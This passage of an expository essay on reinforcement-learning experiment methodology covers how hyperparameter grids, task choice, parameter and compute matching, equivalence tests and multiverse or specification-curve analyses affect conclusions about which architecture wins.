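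Confidence intervals did not reveal the reversal because they measure only how much results vary between runs of the chosen grid. They don't account for other grids the researchers might reasonably have chosen. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose accepting a conclusion only if no search within a stated time budget could have led to the opposite one. This protects against contradictory conclusions but, as they point out, doesn't guarantee that the accepted conclusion is true.

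*A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data* (2023) notes that a coarse grid can miss the best value, while a very fine one makes it more likely that some value scores best only because of noise. In one of its experiments, searching a full grid led to a worse final result than searching a small random part of it. A grid's range is easier to check than its spacing. If the best value lies at the edge, Patterson and colleagues advise extending the grid and running it again before comparing algorithms.

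### The task, the parameters and the computation

Testing on one task doesn't show whether a result holds on other tasks, just as testing at one learning rate doesn't show whether it holds at other rates. Zheng and colleagues found that one rule of the game Craftax apparently changed the effect of network size. A larger network outperformed a smaller one at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ training operations but did worse at 3 × 10¹⁴.

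They trace this to the door out of the first level, which is open from the start, whereas on later levels the agent has to defeat eight enemies to open the door. Agents first learned to fight, and then largely gave up fighting on their way to the door, so they could reuse capacity instead of needing more. The smaller network was also trained on more of the game for the same computation. The explanation is a conjecture, although records of what the agents achieved support it. A sweep over size at the middle budget alone would have favoured the small network for reasons peculiar to this game.

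Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing algorithms on another, with no overlap. This prevents researchers from choosing a configuration for how well it happens to suit the games in the final comparison.

Extra parameters could also explain a reported gain. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on three architectures designed for agents that learn many tasks at once, including one that routes different tasks through different parts of the network and one that combines several expert networks. They widened a plain network with three hidden layers, keeping its parameter count no higher than that of each specialized architecture. On sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, with ten seeds, the plain network matched or beat all three.

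This is good evidence that size explains much of the reported progress on these tasks. It is not conclusive about the published methods, because McLean and colleagues left out additional training techniques that two of them used, and used the same hyperparameters for all the networks. They also found that most of the benefit came from a larger critic, since shrinking the critic hurt performance substantially while shrinking the actor made little difference. A comparison that matches only the total number of parameters could therefore be unfair if one architecture puts more of them in the critic.

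*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a three-by-three grid of depths and widths that runs from 2.39 to 80.15 million parameters. Because that is a 34-fold increase, the grid needs a control for size. Such a control can also favour depth, as it did for the narrow eight-layer networks of Wang and colleagues.

Networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation per frame, so agents given equal computation can train on different amounts of experience. Suppose two agents each get 10¹⁵ operations, and one network needs 10 million operations per frame while the other needs 40 million. The first trains on 100 million frames and the second on 25 million. Giving both the same number of frames would give the second four times as much computation. A fair comparison depends on which resource is scarce. Frames matter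 most if experience comes from a real robot, while computing time may matter more in a fast simulator.

In Zheng and colleagues' best result, an LSTM agent scored 54.0% on Craftax, while the previous published best, a transformer agent, scored 20.6%. But the LSTM agent trained on 135 billion frames and the transformer on 4 billion, so the result doesn't show that LSTMs suit the game better than transformers. Zheng and colleagues say openly that they were not trying to save data.

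### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Researchers often cite the lack of a significant difference between configurations as evidence of low variation. But a nonsignificant result can occur either because any difference is negligible or because the experiment was too small to detect a meaningful one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test, which can distinguish between these cases.

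The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the true difference is above the margin, and the other to reject the possibility that it is below minus the margin. If M₁ and M₂ are the means, SE is the standard error of their difference and Δ is the margin, the test statistics are

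t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + Δ)/SE and t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ)/SE.

The two configurations count as equivalent if t_L is large enough and t_U is far enough below zero. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

Suppose two configurations have means of 101 and 100, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the margin is 5. The result depends on the number of seeds:

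| Seeds per configuration | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.8 to 8.8 | Undecided |
| 100 | −1.3 to 3.3 | Equivalent within 5 points |

An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either row, but only the second row supports a claim of low variation. With very many seeds, a difference can be significant but still within the margin, meaning it is real but too small to matter.

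Establishing equivalence takes more runs than most groups expect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates that two equal groups need about 70 observations each for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within half a standard deviation. Twelve configurations would therefore need 840 runs. By the same formula, five seeds per configuration are enough to establish equivalence only within about two standard deviations. Even if two configurations in the SAINT grid had identical means, the 90% interval for their difference would be about ±860 points, or 6% of the average return.

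To claim that all twelve configurations are equivalent, a researcher has to show that each of the 66 pairs is equivalent. A weaker claim is often enough. For example, a user who plans to copy the default configuration only needs to know that it is not much worse than any of the others, which takes eleven one-sided tests.

No universal rule sets the margin. Drug regulators treat two versions of a medicine as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their effects in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For an architecture, a natural choice is a fraction of its lead over the baseline. Differences of 5 points between configurations would not change which architecture a user should choose if the lead is 20 points, but they could if it is 3. The researcher should choose the margin before looking at the results, since almost any sweep passes if the margin is wide enough.

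### Counting the configurations that agree

Statisticians and psychologists face a similar problem when they choose how to analyze data. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis for every reasonable combination of choices. They applied it to a study reporting that the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depended on whether they were single (p = 0.012). Preparing the data involved five decisions, including which days of the cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating one partner counted as single. These decisions could be combined consistently in 120 ways. The interaction was significant in only seven of them, close to the six expected by chance.

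Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a related method in *Specification Curve* (2015; journal version 2020). A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. Researchers list the specifications they can justify, plot the results together, and test whether the whole set could have arisen by chance. *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of birth order and personality in which about 10% of the specifications for one trait gave a significant effect. The researchers shuffled the birth-order labels 500 times and repeated the analysis to find out how often chance would produce that many.

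*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposed treating hyperparameters as a multiverse too, and Bell and colleagues applied this idea when they compared optimizers. The analogy is limited because a psychologist who reports only the most favourable specification misleads readers, while someone training an agent can use its best configuration as long as new seeds confirm that it is good. An architecture can therefore be useful even if it doesn't outperform the alternatives at every hyperparameter setting.

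Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman object in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that readers tend to treat a result that appears in most specifications as probably true, even though the count depends on which specifications the researchers chose to include. In the invented grid, the new architecture wins three of three comparisons at the fixed learning rate, but three of nine across all three rates. If the researchers added two higher rates at which the baseline fails completely and the new architecture still learns, it would win nine of fifteen. The best configuration of each architecture could be the same in all three cases.

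The conclusion drawn from a grid can depend on which specifications it includes. One team ran a specification-curve analysis of three data sets on teenagers' use of digital technology and concluded that any link with well-being was small. Another team disagreed with some of the first team's analytic choices, ran its own analysis of the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. A political-science study with 3.6 billion specifications reported that results in the field varied widely, but a critic found that much of the variation came from specifications that did not suit the question.

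One reply is to restrict the analysis to assumptions that someone is willing to defend. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) did this for three well-known cases. One result still looked fragile, another was unstable because of specifications that could not be justified, and the third no longer looked fragile. The paper also recommends reporting how much of the disagreement comes from the assumptions. This approach still requires judgement, but it makes the judgement explicit so that critics can challenge it.

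*IPMAN* (2026) describes another reply, which many researchers in the field favour. They would use the multiverse to find out which choices change the result, not to estimate how often the result is true. On that reading, the useful finding in the invented grid is that the learning rate decides the winner, which holds whether the count is three out of nine or nine out of fifteen. *IPMAN* adds that the usual plots make such patterns hard to see. A table of results grouped by learning rate would be more helpful than the total number of wins.

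### What a grid does well

Even a grid too small to rank its configurations can rule out dependence on one lucky value. Each configuration gets its own training runs, so a fluke at three blocks and four heads is unlikely to recur at all the neighbouring settings. If the lead persists there, and the baseline has enough runs to rule out its own bad luck as the explanation, then the gain does not come from that one choice.

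A grid can also expose a cliff, where a small change in a setting causes a large drop in performance. In the invented example, the five-block baseline falls from 84 to 60 when the learning rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.001. Drops that large are visible with few seeds, and a user needs to know about them even if the best score is high.

Wide, flat regions are equally useful to know about. Bell and colleagues tuned two hyperparameters of a simple classifier using two searches with the same number of trials. The first looked for the best score and found what looked like a single good region. The second was designed to cover the whole space and found a long plateau, where one value could change freely as long as the other changed with it. The best scores were similar, but only the broader search showed how much freedom users had in choosing the values.

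With enough data, a grid can be used to predict good settings for experiments that would take too much computation to tune. Zheng and colleagues used results from their smaller compute budgets to predict the best learning rate and batch size for a budget ten times as large, then ran the full grid at that budget to check. In Starpilot, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and the best configuration scored 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8.
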